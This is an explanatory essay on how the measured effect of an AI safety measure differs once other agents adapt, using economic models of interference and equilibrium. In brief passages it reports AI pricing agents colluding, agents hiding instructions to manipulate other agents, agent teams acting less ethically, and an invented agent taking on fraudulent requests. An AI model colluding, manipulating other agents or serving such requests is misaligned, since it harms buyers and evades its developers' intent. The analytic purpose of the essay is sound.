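# Does a safety measure tested on one AI system still work once the systems around it adapt? Partial-equilibrium and equilibrium effects

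## What does testing a safety measure on one of several AI systems measure?

A safety measure is a change that a developer makes to an AI system to reduce harm, such as extra training, a filter, a written instruction or a limit on the tools the system can use. The usual test is to run the system with and without the measure and compare the results. This is simple enough for a system that works alone, but harder for an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks over many steps) that works among other agents, because those agents may behave differently once the first one has changed. Economists have the same problem with subsidies and taxes, so they distinguish the effect of a change while everyone else behaves as before from its effect after everyone has adjusted.

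Suppose two AI agents, A and B, built by different companies, sell goods for clients in the same online marketplace. Some clients want things that harm buyers, such as fake reviews or a listing that hides a fault in a used car. A's developer trains A to refuse these requests and does nothing to B. In a test, A takes 10 fewer harmful actions per 1,000 tasks than it did before the training.

The test result is the same however B reacts, but how much safer the marketplace becomes depends on B. If B does not react, buyers suffer 10 fewer harmful actions for every 1,000 tasks that A handles. But the clients A turned away still want fake reviews, and B may take them on. A's record then looks as good as it did in the test, while buyers benefit less or not at all, or end up worse off if B writes more convincing fakes. B's developer might also notice that buyers trust A's listings more and train B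 the same way, in which case harm falls by more than the test suggested.

### Two outcomes, one of which never happens

Statisticians define the causal effect of a treatment on a unit, such as a person or a firm, as Y(1) minus Y(0), where Y(1) is the outcome the unit would have with the treatment and Y(0) is the outcome the same unit would have without it. These two values are called potential outcomes. For A, Y(1) is the number of harmful actions in 1,000 tasks with the safety measure and Y(0) is the number without it, so the effect is the difference, minus 10.

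With people, researchers see only one of the two values. Someone with a headache either takes an aspirin or does not, and the outcome of the other choice stays unknown. Randomised trials deal with this by letting chance decide who receives the treatment. The two groups are then alike on average, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average effect.

A developer can copy A, give the safety measure to one copy, and run both on the same 1,000 tasks. Apart from random variation between runs, this shows both potential outcomes, which is an advantage over medicine. But the developer can't copy B, the clients, or the marketplace, because it doesn't have them. The test therefore needs stand-ins for them, such as a fixed list of tasks or a simulated customer who follows the same script in both runs.

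Choosing those stand-ins means choosing a counterfactual, the imagined alternative with which the tester compares an outcome. Every counterfactual changes one thing and holds others fixed. With aspirin, what to hold fixed is too obvious to need stating. Maté (2026), in *What Is a Causal Effect When Firms Interact?*, a working paper in econometrics, examines cases where it is not obvious. If a government subsidises one manufacturer, its competitors may cut their prices, which then changes how much the subsidised firm sells. The firm's outcome "with the subsidy" has no definite value until someone specifies how far the competitors may adjust. Maté argues that this remains true even for a researcher who knows exactly which firms affect which, so more data would not help.

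The same ambiguity arises in the marketplace. "A's harmful actions with the safety measure" could mean the harmful actions A takes when B behaves as it did on the day of the test, or as it will six months later.

### When one unit's treatment reaches another

The simple definition of a causal effect is safe under an assumption called no interference: one unit's outcome does not depend on whether other units receive the treatment. It forms the main part of what statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. (The other part is that the treatment comes in only one version.)

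In a trial of a blood pressure pill, the assumption is plausible, because one participant's pill normally has no effect on another's blood pressure. But it can fail if two participants share a house. Suppose the pill makes the one who cooks crave salt. The other then eats saltier food, so that person's blood pressure depends on both people's treatments. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, a guide for medical researchers, has a similar example about breastfeeding. One baby's weight does not normally depend on whether another baby is breastfed, but in poor or crowded places it might, because babies who aren't breastfed can have weaker immune systems and infections then spread more easily. So whether the assumption holds depends on the surroundings as well as on the treatment.

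The assumption that treating one person doesn't affect others routinely fails for vaccines. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) traces the idea of such effects back to the physician Ronald Ross, who in 1916 described "dependent happenings", events whose frequency depends on how many people they have already affected. In the main trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill over almost equal observation time, which gives an efficacy of 95%. That figure compares people who lived through the same epidemic. It doesn't measure how far cases would fall in a town where most people are vaccinated, since vaccinated people may also infect fewer of their neighbours.

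Such a comparison can miss a large effect. *Assessment of Vaccine Herd Protection* describes a reanalysis of a cholera vaccine trial in Matlab, Bangladesh. Researchers grouped more than 6,000 clusters of related households by how many of the people in and around them had received the vaccine, then counted cholera cases among people who had received only a placebo. Of these placebo recipients, 7 in 1,000 fell ill where vaccine coverage was lowest, compared with 1.5 in 1,000 where it was highest. Some of the gap may have other causes, because coverage depended partly on people's willingness to take part, and neighbourhoods where more people were willing may differ in other ways. Still, comparing vaccine and placebo recipients within the well-covered clusters would have missed any protection the placebo recipients got from their neighbours' vaccination.

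A's safety measure is more like the vaccine than the pill because it can affect B too. But while a vaccine that reduces infection tends to protect bystanders, A's measure could make B either safer or less safe.

A safety measure applied to one AI system, A, can affect another, B, in different ways. Imbens (2024), in *Interference and Complex Experiments*, a lecture for economists, distinguishes interference through other units' treatments from interference through their outcomes. If B's developer reads about A's new training and copies it, B is responding to A's treatment. If B picks up the clients whom A turned away, B is responding to A's behavior, which is the outcome here. This second kind of effect can spread to a third system and eventually back to A.

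Imbens warns that we may learn very little from an experiment without some limit on who can affect whom. If agents A and B may each have the measure or lack it, A has four potential outcomes instead of two, one for each combination. With twenty agents, A has more than a million, and a tester will only ever see a handful of them.

### What B might do, and where it might end

In game theory, an agent's policy is the rule by which it turns what it observes into actions. Suppose B's policy is to accept any client who pays. B will then take on the clients A rejects without any change in its policy. Adaptation is a change in the policy itself, through retraining, new instructions or what the agent stores in its memory. A test that included an exact copy of today's B could show how B reacts under its present policy, but not what B's developer will do next month after looking at the sales figures.

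An agent's best response is the policy that best serves its own objective, given the other agents' policies. If B's objective is to earn commission, regardless of the effect on buyers, and the marketplace rarely punishes fake reviews, B's best response to A's safety measure is probably to accept every client A rejects. If the marketplace bans sellers it catches, and B is now the only one left to catch, B's best response may be to reject those clients too.

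A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing its policy alone. Each policy is therefore a best response to the others. Such an equilibrium can be harmful. Suppose that A and B both post fake reviews, and that either would lose sales if it stopped while the other continued. Both continue, even though they might earn just as much if they stopped together. A safety measure like the one A received disrupts this equilibrium by fixing part of A's policy, so that A rejects the harmful requests whether or not that is profitable. What the two agents end up doing then depends on B's best response to A's new policy.

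A system may have several equilibria, and real agents may not reach any of them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight AI agents with identical costs each tried to maximise their own profit. If such a game lasts one round, the textbook equilibrium is a price at or just above cost. The agents instead colluded, and they kept matching one another's prices after the researchers removed their private channel. High prices can also be an equilibrium when sellers meet repeatedly, so knowing the agents' objectives would not have been enough to predict the result.

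### Three questions inside "did it work?"

Someone who asks whether A's safety measure worked may mean any of three quantities. The own effect now is the change in A's harmful actions while B and the clients behave as they did before. The own effect after adaptation is the change in A's harmful actions once B, the clients and anyone else have adjusted. The system effect is the change in harmful actions by all the agents in the marketplace combined. The table gives plausible values for the invented case, starting from the test result of 10 fewer harmful actions.

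| What B does | Own effect now | Own effect after adaptation | System effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not react | 10 fewer | 10 fewer | 10 fewer |
| Takes over the business A declines | 10 fewer | Probably more than 10 fewer | Less than 10 fewer, perhaps no change |
| Imitates A | 10 fewer | Perhaps less than 10 fewer | Probably more than 10 fewer |

The results in the middle column depend on where dishonest clients go. If B takes over the harmful business, they soon learn to go straight to B. Fewer of them approach A, so A has fewer chances to fail and its record improves further, while buyers are no better off. If B imitates A, those clients have nowhere else to go. Some will come back to A with better disguised requests, and a few will get through. A's record then gets a little worse even though the marketplace has become safer. The own effect and the system effect can therefore move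 in opposite directions, so the first may not be even a rough guide to the second.

A system effect also has to be measured as a count of harmful actions. Test results are usually rates, such as harmful actions per 1,000 tasks, and the rates of different agents can't be added together. If B gains honest and dishonest clients in the same proportion as its existing ones, its rate stays the same but more buyers are cheated.

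Vaccine researchers have had separate names for these quantities for decades. In Halloran's scheme, the total effect compares vaccinated people in a partly vaccinated population with people in an unvaccinated population. This corresponds to A's own effect after adaptation. The indirect effect compares the unvaccinated people in the two populations, and corresponds to the change in B. The overall effect compares the averages of the two whole populations, and corresponds to the system effect, which covers the whole marketplace. To estimate any of these effects, researchers need several populations, because one town may differ from another for reasons unrelated to vaccination. By the same logic, a test on a single agent cannot estimate a system effect, however many tasks it includes.

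The test on A is still right for A's developer, who is responsible for what A does and so needs to measure the own effect. The company that runs the marketplace cares about the total. A regulator considering requiring the safety measure for every agent needs a third quantity, the difference between a marketplace where all agents have it and one where none do. Imbens treats this all-or-none comparison as the main quantity of interest and warns that it can be hard to estimate.

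### Agents that already affect each other

Some of this already happens in practice. AI companies are rolling out agents that shop for customers, and according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026), some online retailers accept them while others, including Amazon, respond by blocking them. Agents run by independent operators also meet on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) has recorded attempts to manipulate other agents and to hide instructions in what they read.

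Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a clear example of interference between agents. In this week-long market, AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. The company ran several versions of the market and varied which of its models represented whom. When the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, was the seller's agent, the average price was $24.18 if the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 represented the buyer and $18.63 if Opus did. The price a seller's agent got therefore depended on the buyer's agent. All the agents came from one company and the participants were volunteers from its staff, so the dollar amounts may not carry over to other markets.

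Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) talked with companies for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, and found that few organisations were yet deliberately connecting their agents to one another in mid-2026. They expect agents from different companies to interact more and more often, and they warn that the resulting failures cannot be broken down into the failures of individual agents.

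Making every agent safe on its own may not make the group safe. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents which faithfully serve their owners can still end up in conflict if the owners want incompatible things. In tests reported in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), teams of AI agents behaved less ethically than single agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) likewise found that safety training on single Claude models did not automatically carry over to teams of them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the fair point that no study of this kind establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so some of the trouble may have come from individual members. These experiments also compare a team with a lone agent, whereas in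 the marketplace case A and B are together from the start and the unknown is how B changes after A does.

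## Why do economists separate partial-equilibrium from equilibrium effects?

Economists met the problem of B's response when they tried to work out how much trade unions raise wages. The obvious method is to compare unionised workers with similar workers who have no union. Suppose the unionised workers earn about 15% more. Unions may have raised their pay by more or less than that, because they may also have changed other workers' pay. If unionised firms hire fewer people at the higher wage, the people they turn away look for work elsewhere and may push wages down there. But some employers pay more to keep a union out, which raises other workers' pay. A gap of about 15% could therefore mean that unions raised their members' pay by 10% and cut other workers' pay by 5%, or that they raised members' pay by 20% and other workers' pay by 5%.

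H. Gregg Lewis, a labour economist at the University of Chicago, defined these quantities separately in *The Effects of Unions on Industrial Wage Differentials* (1962). He compared an industry's average wage with what it would be in an economy with no unions, and split the total effect into a direct effect, from unions in that industry, and an indirect effect, from unions in the rest of the economy. He warned that knowing only how unions changed each industry's wages relative to the others isn't enough to tell whether unions raised or lowered wages overall.

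Lewis (1988), in *Union/Nonunion Wage Gaps in the Public Sector*, put the point in symbols. Let W₁ be a worker's wage with a union, W₀ the same worker's wage without one, and V the wage that worker would earn if unions had no power anywhere. Then:

W₁ − W₀ = (W₁ − V) − (W₀ − V)

The left side is the gap between union and non-union pay. The first bracket is what a union worker gains from the existence of unions, and the second is what a non-union worker gains or loses. The gap equals the union worker's gain only if unions leave non-union pay unchanged. Sometimes this is nearly true. In one study Lewis reviewed, which covered 889 American cities, cities that bargained with at least one union paid their non-union departments about 3% more than other cities did. Excluding those departments from the comparison group raised the estimated union gap only from 6.6% to 7.3%.

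A treatment's effect also depends on how many people receive it. Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998), in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, credit Lewis's 1963 book on unions with separating the effect of a union on one worker from its effect when a whole industry unionises. One worker's contract is too small to change prices. If every firm in the industry has to pay more, prices rise, customers buy less and the firms need fewer workers.

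A partial-equilibrium effect is the effect on the treated unit when everyone else's outcomes stay the same. In a large market, economists usually calculate it by holding prices and wages fixed, because these are the main way strangers affect one another. A general-equilibrium analysis lets prices and wages move until supply matches demand in every market, at which point nobody has a reason to change what they are doing.

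### Lucas's argument

By the early 1970s economists were using large statistical models to advise governments. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that these models could not do the job, even if they forecast well. Their general form was:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, x(t) is the outside influences on it, including tax rates, and ε(t) is random variation. θ is a set of numbers that describe how people behave, such as the share of extra income that households spend. Economists estimated θ from past data, put different tax rates into x, and calculated what would happen to y. This works only if θ stays the same when taxes change.

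Lucas argued that a model's parameters, θ, generally don't stay fixed when the government changes how it sets taxes. The model's equations consist of people's decision rules. Each person uses the rule that is best for them given what they expect, including how the government will set taxes, so people change their rules when the government changes its own. Lucas therefore replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the government's rule. A new government rule affects the economy both through the taxes themselves and through the change in how people respond to them. Economists can't estimate the second effect from data collected under the old rule unless they also know how θ depends on λ.

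Adaptation is a change in θ, such as when B's developer retrains B. A household that normally spends 80% of any extra income also adapts if it saves a tax cut because it expects taxes to rise again next year.

Lucas used a tax credit to show how large the error can be. The credit refunds part of what a firm pays for new equipment. The leading estimates of its effect assumed that firms expect every tax change to be permanent, but governments used such credits to fight recessions and meant them to be temporary. A firm that expects the credit to end has a reason to buy equipment before it returns to full price. Lucas considered a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one. Because firms expected it to end, switching it on raised the amount of equipment they wanted by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. This was a rough calculation from a simple model,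 and Lucas thought a more realistic one would give a somewhat smaller ratio.

In another of Lucas's examples, equilibrium effects make a policy useless. Sellers produce more when prices turn out higher than they expected, because they partly mistake a general rise in prices for extra demand for their own goods. As long as average inflation is steady, higher inflation consistently goes with higher output. But if the government tries to exploit this by keeping inflation high, sellers come to expect it and output falls back to its earlier level. A model can therefore give accurate forecasts for years and still give wrong predictions of what happens when a government acts on it.

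The argument is deduced from the premise that people choose the best decision rule available, so it doesn't establish how much their behaviour will change in a given case. Someone who never notices a tax change may not respond at all. Lucas also argued that economists have some hope of predicting how people will respond to a policy rule only if the government has announced it and people understand it. If the government instead makes a series of unexplained decisions, people work out the pattern slowly and their response is unpredictable.

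### A subsidy that mostly cancels itself

Heckman and colleagues calculated how much the two effects could differ for a national subsidy to college tuition in the United States. Researchers usually estimate the effect of tuition by comparing enrolment in places with different fees, then assume that a national cut would work the same way. The three economists instead built a model of the whole economy, which *Human Capital Formation and General Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (Heckman, Lochner and Taber, 1999) describes in more detail. People in the model differ in age, ability to learn and initial skills. They decide whether to go to college based on lifetime earnings, tuition and how much they would like or dislike studying. Employers pay each type of worker what one more worker of that type would add to output, so graduates earn less as they become more common.

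The economists set the model up to match the American economy of the mid-1980s, then added a $500 subsidy and a tax to pay for it. College attendance rose by 5.3% with wages fixed, but by only 0.46% when wages could adjust.

In the model, about 4,470 out of every 10,000 people go to college without the subsidy. The subsidy attracts another 237 if wages stay fixed. If wages can adjust, it attracts 24 and 3 others drop out, for a net gain of 21.

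The subsidy makes college cheaper, so more people want to go. More graduates would then compete for graduate jobs and fewer people would compete for the rest, which lowers graduates' pay relative to everyone else's. This makes college a worse investment, so most of the people who wanted to go because of the subsidy decide against it. Even a small fall in graduate wages can cancel the subsidy, because the subsidy lasts only as long as a person's studies, while lower pay lasts a whole career. This is why 21 extra students in 10,000 can move wages enough to deter more than 200 others.

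The subsidy leads some people to leave college, probably because it is the same for every student, while a fall in graduate pay takes the most from those who stood to gain most from a degree. After ten years of work, a degree would have raised the leavers' pay by about 48%, compared with 28% for the people who joined. Some people with good prospects presumably disliked studying so much that they were already close to staying away, and the lower wages were enough to keep them out.

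Standard methods don't allow for this movement in both directions, and they assume that the subsidy doesn't affect anyone else. The effects of a $500 subsidy were too small to see clearly, so the economists raised it to $5,000 to show what happens to everyone else. The table gives the change in the value of lifetime earnings, in 1995 dollars.

| Group | Share of people | Change in earnings before the new tax | Change after tax, tuition and subsidy |
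|---|---|---|---|
| Never go to college | 52.8% | +$9,512 | −$24 |
| Go because of the subsidy | 2.5% | −$4,231 | +$1,529 |
| Stay away because of the subsidy | 0.3% | −$46,711 | −$53,019 |
| Go to college either way | 44.4% | −$7,654 | +$420 |

The method economists call difference in differences treats any change in a comparison group's earnings as something that would have happened anyway. It fails here if the comparison group is the people in the top row, because the subsidy itself raised their earnings by $9,512 by making workers without a degree scarcer. The people who go to college either way don't work as a comparison group either, because the subsidy lowered their wages, so no group in this economy shows what would have happened without it.

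The 5.3% partial-equilibrium estimate is still the right one to use for a small programme. If a charity gave $500 each to a few hundred students, they would have no noticeable effect on national wages.

### What students expect

The 0.46% figure describes the long run, after wages have settled. The effect in the first few years depends on what students believe about future wages. Heckman and colleagues ran the model with two kinds of belief. Under rational expectations, people's forecasts match the true probabilities. Students foresee that graduate pay will fall, so few of them enrol and the effect is very small from the start. Under myopic expectations, students don't foresee this, so many more enrol and the short-run effect is much closer to 5.3%.

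Suppose the government launches the subsidy nationally and measures enrolment a year later. If students are myopic, it will find a large rise, but the rise won't last, because wages will fall once the extra graduates enter the labour market. If students have rational expectations, it will find almost no rise, and that result will hold up. So even a test on the whole population can mislead if it ends too early, and how long it needs to run depends on how people form their beliefs.

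All these figures come from simulations. No government introduced the subsidy, and the tenfold difference depends on the model's assumptions about how wages respond to the supply of graduates and how students respond to wages. The economists tried several other assumptions, including one in which tuition costs rise with enrolment, and the effect remained much smaller when wages could adjust. But these were all variants of one model, so they could share the same mistake.

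In the same model, letting wages and interest rates adjust can even reverse the direction of an effect. In their 1999 article, Heckman and colleagues replaced the model's income tax with a flat tax on consumption, which stops taxing the returns on savings. If wages and interest rates stay fixed, people save more and study less, and college attendance falls by 12.18%. If they adjust, the extra savings lower interest rates, which removes most of the advantage of saving over studying, and attendance rises by 0.13%.

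### When other people's responses add to the benefit

A field experiment in Kenya found responses that made a programme more effective. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied one-off gifts of about $1,000 from the charity GiveDirectly to more than 10,500 poor households. The 653 villages in the study lay close together, so money could easily pass between them. The researchers therefore randomised twice. They first assigned groups of villages at random to high or low saturation, which is the share of villages treated. They then randomly chose which villages to treat, two-thirds of those in the high-saturation groups and one-third of those in the low-saturation groups. In a treated village, every household with a thatched roof received the money.

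About a year and a half after the payments began, recipients were spending $339 a year more than they would have without the programme, and households that received nothing were spending $335 more, in dollars adjusted for local prices. Anyone who compared only the two groups' gains would have concluded that the payments did almost nothing. Both estimates have wide margins of error, but the rise among non-recipients is too large to put down to chance.

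Recipients spent most of the money nearby, and business revenue rose by 65% in treated villages and 48% in untreated ones. Businesses then paid more in wages, which account for most of the extra income of households that got no gift. Consumer prices rose by only 0.1% on average. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar given away added about $2.50 to local incomes over roughly two and a half years. They have little data from the first months, when recipients probably spent the most, so this estimate is less certain than the finding that spending spread to other households. Paul Niehaus, a coauthor, also co-founded GiveDirectly.

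New graduates in the tuition model compete with other graduates, whereas recipients in Kenya became new customers for their neighbours. The researchers suggest, as a plausible guess, that local businesses could serve these customers without raising prices because they had time to spare. The average business outside farming had only 1.9 customers an hour, and a mill owner with no grain to grind waited for someone to bring it. Where shops are already busy, the same gifts might mostly push up prices and leave non-recipients worse off. The money also came from donors outside the area. If the Kenyan government had raised it by taxing the same villages, as the tuition model's government taxes its own workers, part of the extra spending would have disappeared.

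## How are the two effects calculated in a network?

Other people's responses cancelled most of the college subsidy's effect, while the gifts in Kenya also raised spending among people who received nothing. The results depend on how strongly other people respond and in which direction. Economists express both as numbers. They start with the effect before anyone has adjusted and use these numbers to calculate the effect after everyone has. An example with two agents is enough to show the calculation.

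### Two agents

In the marketplace, A's safety measure removed 10 harmful actions in a test where B could not respond. Let A now stand for the change in agent A's harmful actions over some period, compared with the same period without the measure, and let B stand for the change in agent B's. Suppose that:

A = −10 + aB

B = bA

The number b describes how B responds to A. If b is 0.5, B imitates A and drops one harmful action for every two that A drops. If b is −0.5, B takes over half of the harmful actions that A drops. The number a describes how A responds to B in the same way. The equations are made up for illustration, and real agents need not respond in fixed proportions.

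To get the partial-equilibrium effect on A, hold B's change at zero, which leaves −10. After adjustment, both equations have to be true at once. Putting the second into the first gives A = −10 + abA, and so:

Own effect: A = −10 / (1 − ab)

System effect: A + B = −10(1 + b) / (1 − ab)

Suppose a is 0.25, so A takes one more harmful action for every four that B adds. This could happen if A's clients see their competitors' fake reviews and want some too, and A fulfills a few of their requests despite its training. The table gives rounded results for four values of b.

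| How B responds | b | Own effect | Change in B | System effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not respond | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Drops one harmful action for every two A drops | 0.5 | −11.4 | −5.7 | −17.1 |
| Adds one for every two A drops | −0.5 | −8.9 | +4.4 | −4.4 |
| Adds two for every one A drops | −2 | −6.7 | +13.3 | +6.7 |

The last row is easier to follow round by round. A drops 10 harmful actions, and B responds by adding 20. The extra fakes lead A's clients to push harder, so A adds back 5 harmful actions, and its net change after the first round is −5. But B's 20 was a response to a drop of 10. Now that A's drop is only 5, B's increase shrinks to 10, and A's net change becomes −7.5. The next values are −6.25 and about −6.9, and they converge on about −6.7. A's improvement is therefore smaller than the 10 measured in the test but larger than the 5 calculated after the first round.

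A takes fewer harmful actions in every row. As long as ab is below 1, the divisor 1 − ab is positive, so the own effect is negative. The system effect is the own effect multiplied by 1 + b, so its sign depends on b, while a affects only its size. When b is below −1, the system effect is positive, because B adds more than one harmful action for each one A gives up, and the marketplace becomes more dangerous.

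A's record doesn't show which case applies, because the change in A's harmful actions depends only on the product of a and b. If a is 0.25 and b is −2, A's harmful actions fall by 6.7 and the marketplace total rises by 6.7. If a is −0.25 and b is 2, A's harmful actions also fall by 6.7, but the total falls by 20.

A negative a is plausible too, because dishonest clients may learn to go straight to B. If a is −0.25 and b is −2, the drop in A's harmful actions doubles to 20, while B's harmful actions rise by 40. A's developer would think the safety measure was working twice as well as in the test, but buyers would face 20 more harmful actions than before.

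The same equations apply when a regulator requires the measure for both agents. Suppose B's training also removes 10 harmful actions when tested alone, so that B = −10 + bA. The two test results add up to a reduction of 20. But with a at 0.25 and b at −2, the total number of harmful actions falls by only 1.7, because most of the reduction from B's training only offsets B's response to A.

These formulas apply only when ab is between −1 and 1. Outside that range, each round of responses is at least as large as the one before, so the agents never settle into the state the formulas describe.

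### Any number of firms

Maté's working paper, which has a single author, does this calculation for any number of firms. The model is:

Y = ρWY + βD + Xγ + ε

Y lists each firm's outcome, such as how much it produces. D is a list of ones and zeros showing which firms receive the treatment, and β is what the treatment adds to a firm's outcome before anyone responds. X contains characteristics that firms had before the treatment, such as size and location, and γ gives the effects of those characteristics. ε is everything else that influences a firm's outcome.

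The remaining term describes how firms affect one another. W is a table with a row and a column for every firm. The entry wᵢⱼ is how much weight firm j's outcome has in firm i's outcome, and the diagonal is zero because no firm is its own neighbour. Researchers often scale W so that each row adds up to one. WY is then the average outcome of each firm's neighbours, and ρ measures how strongly firms respond to it. If ρ is 0.4, a firm's outcome rises by 0.4 when all its neighbours' outcomes rise by 1.

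Y appears on both sides of the equation because every outcome depends on other outcomes. Moving ρWY to the left and solving gives:

Y = (I − ρW)⁻¹(βD + Xγ + ε)

I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Multiplying by the inverse, (I − ρW)⁻¹, corresponds to dividing by 1 − ab in the example with A and B. The i-th diagonal entry of this inverse is the total change in firm i's own outcome per unit of direct effect on firm i. The other entries in column i are the resulting changes in the other firms' outcomes.

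Maté then treats one firm, leaves the rest untreated, and varies which firms may respond: none, the direct neighbours, or all of them.

| Effect | What stays fixed | Size for the treated firm i | The treatment must be unrelated to unobserved influences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial equilibrium | All other firms' outcomes | β | Firm i |
| Local interaction | The outcomes of firms that are not direct neighbours, and all further feedback | β, with a spillover of ρwⱼᵢβ to each neighbour j | Firm i and its direct neighbours |
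| Network equilibrium | Only the other firms' treatments | β times the i-th diagonal entry of (I − ρW)⁻¹ | Every firm in the network |

The last column lists what economists call exogeneity conditions, which apply after the researcher has accounted for X. Even the first condition fails if a government subsidises firms that it privately expects to grow, because those firms would have done better without the subsidy too. The second fails if the government chooses firms whose suppliers are about to expand, because the treatment is then related to influences on the firms' neighbours. The third rules out such links anywhere in the network. Choosing firms by lottery satisfies all three.

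Maté also assumes that the treatment leaves W unchanged, so firms affect the same neighbours as before. This assumption would fail in the marketplace if A's refusals sent clients to an agent that had never competed with A.

Maté defines the local-interaction effect inconsistently. The definition in the main text compares the treated firm's outcome before and after its neighbours have responded, so it includes the treated firm's reaction to them. For A and B with b at −2, this gives the first-round figure of −5. The appendix formula stops one step earlier, after the neighbours respond but before the treated firm reacts. It would give −10 for A, the same as the partial-equilibrium effect, and +20 for B. The table above follows the appendix.

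A more serious problem is that two of the proofs contradict each other if there is any feedback. One sets the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated firms equal to β, and the other sets it equal to the network-equilibrium effect.

The second version is the right one for data from a real economy, because the neighbours have already responded by the time anyone measures outcomes. Menzel (2025) argues more generally in *Fixed-Population Causal Inference for Models of Equilibrium* that, in experiments on interacting units, the apparent direct effect of a treatment already includes feedback through other units. A researcher who wants β has to estimate that feedback and remove it. The test on A, by contrast, measured the partial-equilibrium effect directly but provided no information about feedback.

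### How much comes back to the treated firm

When responses shrink from one round to the next, the inverse equals an endless sum:

(I − ρW)⁻¹ = I + ρW + ρ²W² + ρ³W³ + …

Each term is one round of responses. I is the direct effect on the treated firm. ρW is the response of its neighbours, and this round doesn't affect the treated firm because the diagonal of W is zero. ρ²W² is the response of the neighbours' neighbours, which include the treated firm whenever influence runs both ways. Spillovers to other firms therefore start with the ρ term, while feedback on the treated firm starts with the ρ² term. If ρ is 0.4, ρ² is only 0.16.

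For A and B, the own effect is −10(1 + ab + (ab)² + …). If a = 0.25 and b = −2, the terms are −10, +5, −2.5 and so on, and their running totals match the rounds above.

The series also limits how far the own effect can move. Suppose that no weight in W is negative, that each row adds up to one, and that ρ lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying W by itself produces another table with no negative entries and rows that add up to one, so no entry in W², W³ or any later power can exceed 1. Feedback changes the own effect by a proportion equal to the firm's diagonal entries in ρ²W², ρ³W³ and the later terms, added together. In absolute size, that proportion can be at most:

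ρ² + |ρ|³ + |ρ|⁴ + … = ρ² / (1 − |ρ|)

At ρ = 0.4 this is 0.27, so letting everyone adjust changes the effect on the treated firm by at most 27%.

Maté calculated both effects for an artificial economy with β = 1, ρ = 0.4, and a sparse network based on firms' geographic and economic characteristics. The partial-equilibrium effect is 1.000 for every firm. The network-equilibrium effect averages 1.037 and varies with a firm's position in the network. The average gap is 0.037, about a seventh of the bound if each row of the network matrix sums to one.

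The bound is loose because it assumes that, from the second round on, everything firms pass along returns to the firm that started it. When two firms respond only to each other, a change returns to the first firm only every second round, so the gap is 0.16/0.84, or 0.19, which is below the bound. With more neighbours, most of the response goes to other firms. If a firm has five neighbours and each of them also spreads its attention equally over five, only a fifth of the second round's 0.16 returns, which is 0.032 and close to Maté's average.

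The part of the effect that doesn't return to the treated firm goes to other firms, so the system effect can be large even when adjustment changes the own effect only slightly. *Bayesian model averaging with the integrated nested Laplace approximation* (2019) gives β/(1 − ρ) as the average total impact, which is the sum of the changes in all firms' outcomes. With Maté's values, and again if rows add up to one, this is 1.67, of which the treated firm gets about 1.04 and the others share 0.63. The partial-equilibrium figure of 1 is therefore about 4% too low as an estimate of the own effect and 40% too low as an estimate of the system effect. Maté's simulation compares only own effects, so it leaves out most of the difference that adjustment makes.

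The simulation also can't produce the reversal in the last row of the A and B table. Maté's weights are never negative and the same ρ applies to every firm, so all firms respond in the same direction. With ρ at 0.4, a subsidy to one firm raises its neighbours' outcomes. This is more realistic for a firm's suppliers than for the rival manufacturers in Maté's main example, who would probably lose sales.

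Menzel derives a version without this restriction. If responses are smooth, meaning they have no sudden jumps, a small enough change near an equilibrium has almost the same effect as in a linear model. Each unit can then respond differently to each other unit, positively or negatively. A and B are the two-unit case. Whether a drop of 10 harmful actions counts as small depends on how B behaves. If B's developer ignores modest changes in sales but retrains B after a large one, the linear formula will fail for large changes, where the response matters most.

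### Why the estimate of ρ was wrong

To test whether a researcher could recover these effects from data, Maté also generated many artificial datasets from the model, with treatment assigned independently of the unobserved influences, and estimated β and ρ from each one using the true network. In a second version, treatment was linked to firms' unobserved productivity, which broke the exogeneity conditions.

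| Quantity | True value | Average estimate, exogenous treatment | Average estimate, treatment linked to productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.978 |
| ρ | 0.400 | 0.703 | 0.683 |
| Network-equilibrium effect | 1.037 | 1.126 | 1.124 |

The estimate of β is nearly right, but the estimate of ρ is about 75% too high even with the correct model and network. Chance can't explain the error in ρ, because in the second version, where Maté reports the spread, the estimates average 0.283 too high with a standard deviation of 0.052.

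Maté doesn't name the estimator, so the cause is uncertain. One possible cause is ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data. Suppose a firm has a good year for reasons unrelated to its neighbours. Its success raises its neighbours' outcomes, which then enter the regression as a possible cause of the firm's success, although they are partly a result of it. Least squares can't separate the two directions of influence. *Flexible nonlinear spatial autoregressive models under spatial confounding* (Geniaux, 2026) describes least squares as inconsistent for the simplest model of this type, which means that its estimates don't approach the true value however much data is used.

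The direction of the error fits this explanation. Wang and Jadbabaie (2025), in *Weak Identification in Peer Effects Estimation*, prove that least squares overestimates ρ when the true value is positive. They also show that two-stage least squares avoids this error if the network is not too dense and has few closed triangles. That method uses only the part of the neighbours' outcomes predicted by the characteristics of firms up to two steps away. But their proof assumes that neighbours' characteristics also directly affect a firm's outcome, which is not the case in Maté's model. It also assumes that firms gain more and more neighbours as the network grows, which may not hold in a sparse network.

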